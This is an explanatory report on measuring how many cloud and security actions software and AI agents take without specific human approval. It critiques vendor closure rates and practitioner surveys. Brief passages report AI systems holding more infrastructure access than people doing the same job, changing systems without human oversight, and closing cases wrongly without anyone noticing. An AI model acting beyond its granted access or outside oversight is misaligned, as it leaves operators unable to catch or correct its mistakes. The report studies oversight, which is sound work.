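# Estimating the share of cloud and security actions taken without human approval

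## What is counted: actions, approvals and the share

The unapproved share of cloud and security actions is the proportion of changes to an organisation's computer systems that no person made or individually approved beforehand. For example, a program might cut an infected laptop off from the network while the security staff are asleep, or rent twenty more servers when a shop's website gets busy. Published estimates of the share range from a few percent to nearly all, mainly because their publishers count different things. Any estimate therefore depends on its counting rules, which are hard to understand without some idea of how security teams and cloud engineers work.

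### From an alert to a response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Its work starts with events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Detection tools sift the events and raise an alert, a single warning, when something looks harmful. One attack can set off many alerts, so software or staff group related alerts into a case. If the evidence meets the organisation's criteria, the team declares an incident and tries to contain it, which means stopping it from spreading.

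Most alerts never get that far. In tier-1 triage, the entry-level work, an analyst either closes each alert or escalates it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to an actionable threat. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) draws on fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked the queue as analysts. Most of the effort went into transferring details by hand between unconnected systems, and only a small part of the time went into deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion. That decision changes nothing outside the ticket, so software could close every alert in the queue unaided without acting on a laptop, an account or a server.

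Changes to systems happen at the response stage. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms that many SOCs use for this stage. These platforms run playbooks, which are predefined sequences of steps that block an internet address, isolate a device or revoke a user's access when a given trigger occurs. NIST does not require a person to be involved at this stage. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools contain some incidents automatically and authorising outside parties, such as internet providers, to act for them, while incident handlers keep the ability to choose containment steps manually.

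### How cloud systems change

An organisation that rents computing from a cloud provider changes what it rents by sending requests to the provider's programming interfaces (APIs). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls the system that handles these requests the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* lists the control plane's tasks as creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources. The data plane does the service's everyday work, such as storing and fetching files.

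Requests reach the control plane by several routes. An engineer can click through a web console or type commands, which engineers call "ClickOps". AWS's *From clickops to governed IaC* applies the term to any infrastructure change made outside a version-controlled workflow. An engineer can also merge a change into shared code, and a deployment pipeline then builds it, tests it and puts it live. AWS advises teams that still need human approval in a pipeline to place it just before production and reduce it to a button press. Other software sends requests without a person starting it. For instance, an autoscaler adds servers when load rises and removes them when it falls.

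### Actions and approvals

An action is a change to a system, its settings or who may use it, such as isolating a laptop, disabling an account or deleting a server. Reading data is not an action, which excludes much of the control-plane traffic. Data-plane changes, such as a web shop's database updating with every order, are also excluded because they would far outnumber everything else.

The share also depends on how large a step counts as one action. When someone launches one AWS server, the control plane finds a host with room, allocates a network interface, prepares storage and generates credentials. It makes more sense to count the request as one action, because counting each step would turn one person's command into several unapproved actions.

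Specific approval is a person's decision to allow one particular action, made before that action runs. Standing authorisation is a rule or setting that a person approves once and that lets many later actions run without a new decision.

The distinction is harder to apply when someone approves a type of action in advance. Suppose a manager signed off a playbook last year that disables any account showing signs of a stolen password, and tonight it disables one. IT departments call this arrangement a "standard change", which AWS's *Change Enablement in the Cloud* (2024) describes as documented, proven and usually low-risk work that the organisation authorises in advance. The action still counts as unapproved, because the manager knew nothing about tonight's account. If advance approval counted, the share would be about zero everywhere, since someone at some point switched on every system.

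An autoscaler is the same case. A person sets the thresholds, but nobody decides to add each server. AWS recommends that organisations not use change tickets for resources that deploy without a human trigger, and instead control changes to the scaling group and to the image from which it builds servers. This is sensible, but it means that change tickets omit a whole class of unapproved actions.

A pipeline's actions can be approved or unapproved. A reviewer who approves a code change, knowing that the merge will put it live, has approved that deployment. If an alarm goes off ten minutes later and the pipeline automatically reverses the change, the reversal is unapproved.

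If an analyst sees a list of fifty named laptops and clicks once to isolate them all, that counts as fifty specific approvals, because the analyst knew which actions would run and allowed them beforehand. Whether the analyst read the list is a separate matter. If the analyst instead clicks to isolate anything that matches a pattern from now on, every later isolation runs under standing authorisation.

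Suppose the software gives notice that it will isolate a server in ten minutes unless someone objects. If nobody responds, the action counts as unapproved, because the record looks the same whether people agreed or missed the notice. If someone clicks "go ahead" within the ten minutes, the action counts as approved. If someone vetoes it, it is left out of the count because no action ran.

A person who types the command to delete a server has performed the action themselves. The deletion therefore counts toward the total but not toward the unapproved share, even if nobody else approved it. By contrast, a person who asks an AI agent to "fix the slow website" has specified only a goal. If the agent then decides on a restart and carries it out, no person chose the restart.

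Outsourced actions are awkward to classify. The security company Sophos sells a service in which its own staff watch customers' systems. In Collaborate mode, the staff take no response action without the customer's consent, unless the customer has chosen an option that lets them go ahead when nobody answers the phone. In Authorize mode, the customer gives only standing authorisation, and the staff act first and notify the customer afterwards. An action that a Sophos analyst chooses and performs in this mode still does not add to the unapproved share, because a person has acted.

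### Levels of authority

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines to current schemes for AI agents. Four levels of automation are enough for counting.

| Authority | What happens | How its actions count |
|---|---|---|
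| Recommend only | Software investigates and advises; a person acts | As a person's actions |
| Act after approval (human in the loop) | Software waits for a person's decision on each action | Approved |
| Act unless stopped (human on the loop) | Software acts while a person watches and can stop or undo it | Unapproved, unless the person also approves the action first |
| Act alone | Software acts under standing authorisation; people see the results later, if at all | Unapproved |

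The ten-minute veto belongs under "act unless stopped". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, already included a level at which the person has only a limited time to veto.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for running online services, has the recent scheme closest to these definitions. It grades a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, from L0 (it only scores data) to L4 (it investigates and carries out pre-approved, reversible actions). In other schemes, a single level can include both approved and unapproved actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At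 the approver level, the agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations. Its unapproved share might be tiny or almost total, depending on how often those situations arise, so a published autonomy level is a poor substitute for a count.

### Authority belongs to the deployment

A more capable system does not necessarily have more autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, scores the two separately. One of the company's agents, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is at the fourth of five capability levels. The company allows it only the third level of autonomy because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt downstream data. At that level, a person may approve an action in advance, or the action may run without approval if someone can reverse it or limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues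 add that a less capable system may get more autonomy within a narrow scope.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes how customers choose whether the Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs cloud services, needs approval before it acts. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Customers set the mode for each response plan and scheduled task, so the same agent can need approval for some tasks and not for others. New agents default to Review, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends emails and chat messages without it.

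The Autonomous label also does not guarantee that every action runs unapproved. According to *Run modes* on Microsoft's Learn site, an agent without permission for a step still prompts a person for temporary access. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent in Review for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous where they always approve. A customer who follows this advice raises its share of unapproved actions without any change to the model.

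A simple script can have more authority to act than an AI agent. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a response system for educational networks and tested it in a laboratory on simulated alerts. Fixed rules set the severity of each alert and select the playbook. If policy allows, a high-risk alert can lead straight to containment, while a medium-risk alert waits for an administrator and a low-risk one goes on a watchlist. The language model writes advice but cannot change the severity, the playbook or the firewall. Banstola and colleagues set a similar limit on their AI agent, which runs whole investigations by itself but has only read-only tools.

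The design by Huynh and colleagues grades alerts by the danger of the attack and requires the least approval for the most serious ones. *AgentSOC* (2026) proposes grading responses by the damage they might do, sending playbooks with a high projected impact to analysts and letting lower-risk ones run. The two designs are compatible, but a company that reports automating its "low-risk" cases has not made clear which kind of risk it means.

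### AI agents and conventional automation

Conventional automation follows fixed rules or scripts, with no learned model choosing the action. In an AI agent, an AI model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a script runs the same action whatever the context, while the company's agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another.

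Some definitions of an AI agent are broader. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition and describe an older tradition that includes "reactive" agents, which follow condition-action rules. An autoscaler would qualify under that usage. A system in which a learned model flags a file as malicious and a fixed rule then quarantines it is harder to classify. The rule chooses the action, so this is conventional automation by the definition above, but the file would not have been quarantined without the model's flag. Any count that includes such systems should list them separately.

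Few of the AI systems in the research literature take action. Of the 22 systems using language models that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six investigate with read-only access and two can make changes. The audit covers only what researchers evaluated, so it cannot show what companies run in production.

### The share

With the terms in place, the unapproved share is

S = Σ(w·u) / Σ(w)

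The sums run over every action in a stated set. For each action, u is 1 if no person performed it or specifically approved it, and 0 otherwise, and w is the action's weight. If every weight is 1, S is the fraction of actions with u = 1.

The formula is trivial. The choices behind it are not, and S has no meaning until somebody makes them:

- **Which actions.** Security responses, cloud changes or both? Production systems only, or test systems too? Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for incidents on test systems and Review for those in production, so including test systems will tend to raise S.
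- **Which weights.** With equal weights, ten thousand routine server launches bury the deletion of one customer database. The weight could instead reflect the number of people affected, the cost of a mistake or the difficulty of undoing the action, but each of these needs a judgement on which honest people will differ.
- **Which period.** A week with a large attack in it will not resemble a quiet one, and a yearly average hides the month in which a company changed its settings.
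- **Whether conventional automation counts.** Including it measures how much happens without people. Leaving it out measures something about AI, and the same company can look very different on the two counts.

Unapproved actions chosen by AI agents can be counted separately from those chosen by conventional automation, with each count divided by the total number of actions. The two shares then add up to S. Dividing an agent's unapproved actions by that agent's own total instead measures how closely people supervise it, and the result can be close to 100% even if the agent hardly ever acts.

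Operators care about S because a mistake in an unapproved action takes effect before anyone can catch it. Huynh and colleagues give the example of mistakenly blocking a shared network address, which may disconnect many legitimate users at once. Auditors need to know whether a person decided on a change, and who. When a change follows from a standing rule, that question is about whoever approved the rule rather than the operator on duty.

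For research on how far society depends on AI, the part of S that comes from AI agents directly measures decisions that people no longer make one by one. Feng and colleagues list loss of human skill and societal disempowerment among the gradual harms that autonomous AI may bring. S would measure only some of this dependence. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts reused the AI agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases where they used the agent. The agent could only read, so none of that work counts towards S.

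## Production figures published by security and cloud vendors

Vendors are well placed to count unapproved actions because their own software carries out many of them. However, they mostly publish the proportion of cases, alerts or incidents that software finished without a person. These figures come from real customers and real attacks, but vendors usually leave out several facts needed to convert them into the share of actions taken without approval.

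### Closed cases

In May 2026, Sophos published one of the fullest sets of figures, covering twelve months of managed detection and response (MDR), the service in which its staff watch customers' systems. AI closed 52% of cases from start to finish without human intervention, within limits that analysts keep adjusting. Sophos also reported 89 seconds from the creation of a case to a fully automated response. The service had 40,000 customers, all on the same operating model.

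The 52% is a share of all MDR cases, but the 89 seconds applies only to cases that AI has authority to resolve. *Sophos Says Agentic SOC Cuts MDR Response Time to 89 Seconds*, published by the trade site MSSP Alert, repeats this restriction. The two figures therefore don't show that Sophos stops half of all attacks within a minute and a half. Sophos does not state how many cases had an automated response, or whether 89 seconds is a mean or a median.

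Closing a case also doesn't always involve an action, because dismissing a false alarm changes only the ticket. Sophos describes the 52% as a measure of all the work AI does autonomously, "not just alert triage or threat containment", but does not say how many closures involved isolating a device or disabling an account.

That gap is large enough to make the 52% nearly useless as an estimate of the unapproved share. Suppose each case that AI closes contains *a* actions on average, each other case contains *b*, and a person performs or approves every action in those other cases. Then

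S = 0.52a / (0.52a + 0.48b)

If most of the AI's closures are false alarms, *a* might be 0.1 while *b* is 1, and S is about 10%. If both kinds of case involve the same number of actions, S is 52%. If the AI typically takes two actions before it closes a case, isolating a laptop and disabling an account, while only half of the analysts' cases need any action and those need just one, S is about 81%. The assumption that people approved every action in the cases they closed may not hold either, because software may isolate a laptop at once and leave the investigation to an analyst.

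The denominator also depends on how Sophos filters its data. Its systems take in tens of millions of detections a day and discard or combine most of them before creating cases. Hovor's *Sophos AI Agents* describes one stage of this filtering, a triage agent that removes duplicates, recognises penetration tests (attacks that a customer has ordered on itself) and cuts alert noise by more than 60%. If Sophos counted detections instead of cases, the AI's share would be far higher, even though the division of work would be the same. A looser filter would probably also raise the 52%, because the extra cases would be easy ones.

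In its marketing brief, *AI speed. Human judgment*, Sophos promises customers specialists who "govern every autonomous action", but it also says that AI handles 52% of cases entirely and acts alone whenever it can. These statements are consistent only if "govern" means setting limits in advance, which is standing authorisation, though a customer could reasonably take it to mean that a person approves each action. The first reading agrees with the May release, where Sophos describes people on the loop for high-volume, well-bounded work and in the loop for high-stakes decisions. The 89 seconds are also measured from the alert in the brief but from the creation of the case in the release. Alerts come before cases, so both can be right only if grouping the alerts takes almost no time.

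Hovor describes a much larger role for analysts. Sophos's two agents triage and investigate, then analysts confirm the findings and take action. If so, AI would take few actions without approval, although Hovor adds that routine, low-severity events are handled automatically. Fixed playbooks, rather than the agents, may carry out those automated responses. The post is undated and calls the two agents a first step, so it may describe an earlier stage of the service.

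Customers' contracts also affect whether an action needs human approval. Sophos does not break down the 52% between Collaborate and Authorize customers, or say whether its AI needs the same consent as its staff in Collaborate mode.

Industry analyst Montenegro (2026), in *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, praised Sophos for publishing production data at all, which few competitors had done, and considered the 52% more important than the 89 seconds. Montenegro called the 52% credible as a directional metric but wanted to know how often automated containment hits something harmless, and how openly Sophos shares that rate with customers. Montenegro is right to ask, and calculating that rate would also require Sophos to count containment actions, which an estimate of S needs. Montenegro was commenting on the release and had not audited its data. Montenegro's employer,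 Futurum, discloses that it works or has worked with many technology companies, including those in the article.

Lumu, a company that looks for signs of intrusion in network data, has published a similar figure. In March, Lumu (2026) reported that its Autopilot product had independently closed 45.3% of all confirmed compromise incidents over the previous twelve months. "Confirmed compromise" is Lumu's own term for an intrusion that its analysis detected after other defences missed it. If Lumu's confirmations are right, the denominator therefore leaves out most of the false alarms in an ordinary alert queue. Lumu does not disclose how many incidents there were, how many customers they came from, or whether the total includes customers who had not switched Autopilot on.

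Lumu's Autopilot can close a confirmed intrusion without making any change itself. When Lumu introduced the product, it listed four possible decisions: monitor the incident, mute it, close it or escalate it. The 2026 release again lists closing and remediating as separate outcomes. Autopilot also checks what a customer's other security tools have already done, so some closures may only record that a firewall had blocked the traffic.

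Much of the automated work seems to be small, judging by Lumu's other figures. Lumu reports 7.2 million workflows that ran without human intervention, but it says in one place that they ran over the past twelve months and in another that they ran since the product's launch in 2024. It also reports saving more than 17,000 hours of manual triage over the past twelve months. If both figures cover the same year, each workflow saved an average of about 8.5 seconds.

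Palo Alto Networks advertises a higher figure in *Fight AI with AI*, where it says its Cortex XSIAM platform can investigate and automatically resolve "up to 90% of cases". The company gives no period, number of cases or number of customers. The figure is also a maximum, so the claim would be accurate even if one customer reached 90% and every other customer stayed below 20%.

### Verdicts on alerts

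Some of the highest percentages measure how software classifies alerts. Microsoft's phishing agent reads the suspicious emails that employees report and decides which are real attacks. Lee (2025), in *What's new in Microsoft Defender XDR at Secure 2025*, wrote that the agent typically clears over 95% of these submissions as false positives, and that at least nine in ten reported emails are harmless bulk mail or spam.

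The second figure makes the first much less impressive. Because at least nine in ten reports are harmless, a program that marked every report harmless without opening it would clear 100% of them and be right at least 90% of the time. The two percentages also do not establish how good the agent is. If 90 of 100 reports are harmless, an agent that clears 95 must have dismissed at least five of the ten real attacks. If 96 are harmless, which is also consistent with the second figure, it could clear 95 and miss no attacks.

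Microsoft published the 95% figure on the day it introduced the agent and did not say what period or how many customers it covered. These clearances are verdicts rather than actions, so they don't count toward the share of actions taken without human approval.

Later Microsoft figures concern how many attacks the agent finds, and Microsoft's accounts of them differ. In November, Microsoft (2025) reported that analysts working with the agent caught up to 6.5 times more malicious emails than professional graders did. Four months later, cristinadagamah (2026) wrote in the Microsoft blog post *Security Copilot in Defender* that the agent itself identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. The later account omits "up to" and attributes the result to the agent rather than to analysts working with it. Microsoft was by then extending the agent to alerts about accounts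 and cloud systems, but the post gave no clearance rate for the new types.

Microsoft also reports in *The agentic SOC* that agents it has tried on its own security team automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in live environments, supervised by its experts. The company does not say whether the experts approve each result or only check occasionally, which would give the agents different levels of authority. In either case, the figure counts investigations rather than actions.

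Google publishes a count without a percentage. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that its triage agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the agent had investigated the same number over the previous year. Google does not disclose how many alerts its customers received in that time, or how many of the 5 million the agent closed. A separate function, still in preview in June, combines agents with fixed playbooks to contain attacks. Ramsey and Chakravarty stress that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions, but this does not establish whether analysts also control less critical ones.

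Google judges its alert triage agent by how often the agent and a human expert reach the same conclusion about an alert, a measure Google Cloud calls "verdict alignment" in *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*. CrowdStrike uses a similar measure and reports that its Charlotte AI triage agent is over 98% accurate. A footnote defines accuracy as the rate at which the agent's decisions match those of CrowdStrike's own MDR team.

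The 98% accuracy figure measures how often the agent agreed with experts, not how often it acted without human approval. An agent could agree with the experts on 98 of 100 alerts and still need a person's approval for every response. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing the mix of alerts. If 95% of them were false alarms, a program that labeled every alert a false alarm would match the experts 95% of the time.

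At its September conference, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that customers can set the level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. Its investigating agents deliver a verdict together with "staged response actions", and analysts then decide. The announcement did not include a count of the actions run under each setting. Such a count would approximate the share of actions taken without human approval in CrowdStrike's products.

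### Counts of containment

Since 2023, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption has isolated devices, disabled compromised accounts and blocked malicious addresses during attacks without waiting for a person to approve each step. According to Microsoft's documentation, security staff stay in control of the investigation and of repairing the affected machines, so people are involved only after containment.

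The figure linked to automatic attack disruption, 35,000 incidents a month, comes from an undated Microsoft blog post about Defender for Endpoint, the company's security software for laptops, phones and servers. The post reproduces trends from Microsoft's 2024 Digital Defense Report, so it cannot be older than that report. After describing a rise in ransomware and attackers targeting identities and devices, Microsoft writes that it "disrupts 35,000 such incidents each month". The sentence does not mention automatic attack disruption, which comes up only later in the post. But the figure plausibly refers to this feature, because in *The agentic SOC* Microsoft credits autonomous attack disruption with containing a similar number, tens of thousands of attacks every month.

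A count like this can't be converted to a share without a denominator. Software disrupted 70% of comparable incidents if Microsoft's customers had 50,000 of them a month, but only 3.5% if they had a million. Even the total number of incidents would not be enough to calculate S, because S is a share of actions and one incident can involve several. The denominator for S would also have to include every account an administrator disabled by hand and every device a customer's own playbook isolated.

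Other figures in the post show that the number of incidents is a poor proxy for the number of actions. Microsoft reports that it disabled and contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months and saved more than 180,000 devices. At 35,000 incidents a month, six months would bring 210,000 incidents, or about 0.6 accounts per incident. The devices cannot simply be added to the accounts, because Microsoft may not have isolated every device it "saved" from encryption. The post also needs careful reading because it reports a 300% fall in a customer's likelihood of being encrypted, and a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

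Whether attack disruption counts as AI depends on which step is being classified. Microsoft's endpoint post describes machine learning that recognises an attack, while *The agentic SOC* describes deterministic controls that follow a set policy. Both can be accurate if a learned model detects the attack and a fixed rule determines the response. At tens of thousands of attacks a month, such mixed systems would add substantially to any count.

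Microsoft says the system acts only when its confidence in an attack exceeds 99.99%. If that confidence were perfectly calibrated, no more than three or four of the 35,000 monthly disruptions would be mistakes. But finding the real error rate requires checking what happened to the accounts and devices afterwards, and Microsoft gives no such rate alongside the figure.

Palo Alto Networks publishes by far the largest count, crediting its AI agents and playbooks with more than 1.2 billion automated actions a year, or about 38 every second. Elsewhere on the same page, the company reports 1.9 billion automated security tasks without stating the period they cover. It does not define an action or a task. If looking up the reputation of an internet address counts as an action, the great majority of the 1.2 billion may have changed nothing. The total also combines actions by agents and playbooks,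 so it does not show how many of them an AI model chose.

### Cloud operations

Cloud companies now sell agents that respond to outages much as security agents respond to attacks. Of these, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which customers can set to wait for approval or to act alone, comes closest to having a published autonomy figure. Microsoft (2026) reported in August that the agent was in use across over 3,000 of the company's internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with up to 50% resolved without human intervention.

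Microsoft's figure is better than most vendor figures because it includes the denominator, 1.5 million incidents. However, "up to 50%" could mean 750,000 incidents, or it could equally be the best result for one service or one month. Microsoft also does not disclose how many of the 3,000 services let the agent act without approval.

As with security cases, a resolved incident may involve no action or several. A burst of errors can stop by itself, and an agent that notices this and closes the ticket has resolved the incident without changing anything. Another incident might need a restart, a rollback and then more servers.

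Microsoft's earlier figures for the same agent are hard to reconcile with the August ones. At the general release in March, Microsoft reported 1,300 deployed agents, 35,000 incidents "mitigated" and over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Another Microsoft post that spring said the agent had handled 35,000 incidents "autonomously" over nine months and saved 50,000 developer hours, an average of about 5,600 hours a month. The hours could be consistent if use of the agent rose steeply and the 20,000 describes only the most recent months. The number of incidents matches the 35,000 disrupted cyberattacks only by coincidence.

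The gap between the incident counts is wider. If the August figure means 750,000 autonomous resolutions, the total grew more than twentyfold in about five months. Some of that may be real growth, since Microsoft was rolling the agent out quickly. Some may come from the change in wording, because incidents that the agent "processed" and somebody later marked as resolved are a broader category than incidents the agent mitigated.

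In March 2026, AWS announced that customers and partners who tried its DevOps Agent in preview had seen up to 75% lower resolution times, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. These figures measure speed and diagnostic accuracy, not the share of actions taken without human approval. One customer, the audiobook company Audible, reported 84% accuracy in a statement that AWS published, so the 94% does not hold for everyone. Audible also said that the agent finds the cause and its engineers reach a resolution faster. Where engineers still make the repair, the agent could speed up every incident without changing the share of actions taken without approval.

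Both companies measure incidents, which are a small and unusual part of cloud operations. Autoscalers and deployment pipelines change systems all day when nothing is wrong. Incident figures cannot show how many of those changes a person approved, and the changes probably far outnumber the agent's repairs.

### What vendor data can establish

Of the main figures, only Microsoft's for Azure comes with the size of its denominator.

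| Figure | Divided by | Period | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos: 52% closed by AI | All MDR cases | Twelve months to May 2026 | 40,000 customers |
| Lumu: 45.3% closed by Autopilot | All confirmed compromise incidents | Twelve months to March 2026 | Customers, number not given |
| Palo Alto Networks: up to 90% resolved | Cases | Not given | Customers, number not given |
| Lee: over 95% cleared | Emails reported by users | Not given | Not given |
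| Microsoft: 35,000 incidents disrupted | Nothing | Each month | Not given |
| Ramsey and Chakravarty: over 5 million alerts investigated | Nothing | About a year | Not given |
| Microsoft: up to 50% resolved | Over 1.5 million incidents | Not given | Over 3,000 internal services |

Vendor data is still the best evidence that software routinely acts without human approval. It records what software did during real attacks and outages, on a scale that no laboratory test or interviews could match. Microsoft's containment counts alone show that companies do not always have a person approve the response to a detected attack.

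The same data can show a trend within one product if the vendor keeps its definitions the same. If Sophos reported 60% next year, with the same filter and the same rule for closing a case, its AI would almost certainly be handling a larger share of the work. Otherwise, the rise might come from a change in what becomes a case. Vendors do change their definitions, as when the Azure figures went from "mitigated" to "resolved" within half a year.

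A vendor sees little of what happens in other companies' products. Microsoft's endpoint post describes a ransomware attack in early 2024 on a multinational that used Microsoft's software on about 2,100 user devices and a competitor's on about 1,000 servers. A count of Microsoft's automated actions would have left out whatever the competitor's software did on the servers. Most large organisations buy from many suppliers. Adding up the suppliers' figures would not solve the problem, because two products can report the same incident and neither may record what an administrator did by hand.

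A closure rate also does not measure whether the closures were correct. Sophos, Lumu and Palo Alto Networks publish closure rates without error rates. When an AI wrongly closes a case as a false alarm, the record looks the same as a correct closure until the attacker does something visible, which may take months. Comparing the AI's verdicts with those of human experts helps, but the experts can miss the same attack.

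The customers are also not representative of all organisations. Sophos aims its MDR service partly at those with no security team of their own, and Montenegro describes mid-sized businesses as its main strength. A business with nobody on duty overnight has good reason to let software act alone, but a bank with its own round-the-clock SOC may not, and Sophos's 52% would not include the bank's actions. The Azure figure comes from an even less typical user, Microsoft, which built the agent, runs the cloud underneath it and can ask the agent's developers to fix problems.

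## Surveys of practitioners

A survey can cover what a vendor's records leave out, because a respondent may know about every product the organisation uses, including scripts its own staff wrote. But survey answers are vaguer than those records. Surveys also count respondents rather than actions, so an organisation where AI acts without approval once a year counts as much as one where it does so every minute.

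Five surveys from late 2025 and 2026 come closest to measuring approval, and a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject sponsored each one. Darktrace, which sells AI for detecting and stopping attacks, published *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, summarised a survey for Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* covers a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs) by Kai, another security company. The other two surveys concern cloud infrastructure. Pulumi, which makes tools for managing it, published *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026), and Teleport, which sells controls on who and what may log in to it, published *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026).

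| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | 1,540 security leaders and staff in 14 countries | October–November 2025 | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | 14% AI can act alone, 70% acts with approval, 13% only recommends, 2% no role, 1% not sure |
| Kohgadai | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Published August 2026 | What AI may do (wording not given) | 44% recommends and a person executes, 30% executes low-risk actions, 13% medium-risk actions too, 13% read-only |
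| SecurityInfoWatch | 500 CISOs at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | 15–29 June 2026 | Whether automated remediation is permitted (wording not given) | 32% yes |
| Pulumi | 510 engineers | Not given | "Do you let AI agents change production infrastructure?" | 19% autonomously, 62% with approval, 9% only outside production, 10% no |
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders, by telephone | December 2025 | How often AI systems change infrastructure "without human oversight" | 43% at least monthly, 12% never, 7% unknown |

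### Permission to act in the SOC

The 14% in Darktrace's survey chose the highest level, at which AI "can act independently, including taking some remediation actions". The word "some" makes this category broad enough to include a SOC that lets AI quarantine suspicious emails but requires approval for everything else. However, a respondent from that SOC could just as reasonably choose the middle level, since its AI mostly acts with approval. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both let customers set AI's authority separately for different tasks, so mixed arrangements are probably common, and a single answer per SOC describes them poorly.

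The 14% may also leave out automation that respondents don't think of as AI. For example, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption isolates devices without waiting for approval, but a respondent who is asked about AI may think only of a chat assistant. Darktrace suspects that some respondents misidentify the types of AI in their own tools.

Darktrace restated the result in an August 2026 article, saying that 86% do not allow AI to take "even small remediation actions" without human oversight. No answer option mentioned small actions. The 86% figure covers everyone outside the top category, including the 2% whose SOCs give AI no role in decisions and the 1% who were not sure.

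According to Kohgadai, 30% in Prophet's survey let AI execute low-risk actions automatically and another 13% extend this to medium-risk actions, for a total of 43%. No respondent grants full unsupervised autonomy. The total seems to show three times as much autonomy as Darktrace's survey, but much of the difference may come from which respondents were counted. Only 40% of Prophet's 250 respondents run AI in their SOC, and the autonomy figures follow a passage about "AI users". If only those 100 or so people answered, the 43% equals about 17% of the whole sample.

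That is close to Darktrace's 14%, but the agreement is partly coincidence. Nearly all of Darktrace's respondents said that AI has some role in their SOC, so the 14% is already close to a share of AI users. Kohgadai also lists no option for AI that acts after approval, which 70% of Darktrace's respondents chose. A respondent with such a system had to choose between AI that only recommends and AI that executes low-risk actions automatically, so some of the 30% may have picked their answer only because no option fit.

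Kohgadai also reports that 57% have a person review every verdict before closure. The base is again probably the 100 or so AI users, although Kohgadai does not say so outright, so that would be about 57 people. Spot checks by senior analysts came second, at 40%, and 5% had no formal process. Respondents could evidently choose several kinds of check, because the shares add up to 153%.

A respondent whose AI isolates laptops before anyone looks at the case could still truthfully say that a person reviews every verdict. The 57% is therefore better evidence of how often AI closes cases alone, which is what Sophos and Lumu publish, than of the share of actions taken without human approval.

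Kai's 32% comes only from CISOs, so the fairest comparison is with the 18% of CISOs who chose the top level in Darktrace's survey. Kai's item, as SecurityInfoWatch reports it, does not mention AI, so a fixed script that installs patches overnight would qualify. The item also concerns vulnerability management (finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them), whereas Darktrace asked about the SOC. More than 60% of Kai's respondents said that validating repairs and automated actions still require human intervention, so "automated" may not always mean unapproved. Kai's fieldwork took place more than half a year later, so some of the difference could be real growth.

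### Changes to cloud infrastructure

Pulumi's question is the clearest of the five. It specifies the actor (AI agents), the action (changing infrastructure) and the place (production), and it separates autonomous changes from those made with approval. The main ambiguity is that "with approval" could mean specific approval, either of a single change or of a plan containing several, or earlier approval of a type of change.

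These answers don't support Pulumi's conclusion that "almost every change still needs manual approval". Pulumi did not count changes, and the 19% of respondents who let agents act alone may account for a large part of them.

Teleport's 43% is more than twice Pulumi's 19%, and differences in the questions' wording could explain much of the gap. Pulumi asked what engineers allow, while Teleport asked how often something happens. An AI system with too much access can make changes that nobody meant to allow, and 70% of Teleport's respondents said their AI systems have more access than a person doing the same job would get.

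Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure is also very broad. It includes machine-to-machine communication and compliance automation, both of which can run on fixed rules, so some of the 43% may have been thinking of conventional automation.

"Without human oversight" doesn't mean the same as "without approval". A leader whose AI systems all run with a human on the loop could honestly answer "never", even though every change ran unapproved. Elsewhere, Teleport describes the same 43% as having AI that affects infrastructure without human "review", which could happen after the change. It describes the 7% as people who don't know how often AI makes "autonomous changes".

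The published answers add up to only 62%. The remaining 38% of respondents presumably said that such changes happen less than once a month, which would mean that about 81% know of at least some. But Teleport does not publish that category, and it describes "at least monthly" as "weekly to constantly", so it is unclear how monthly answers were counted.

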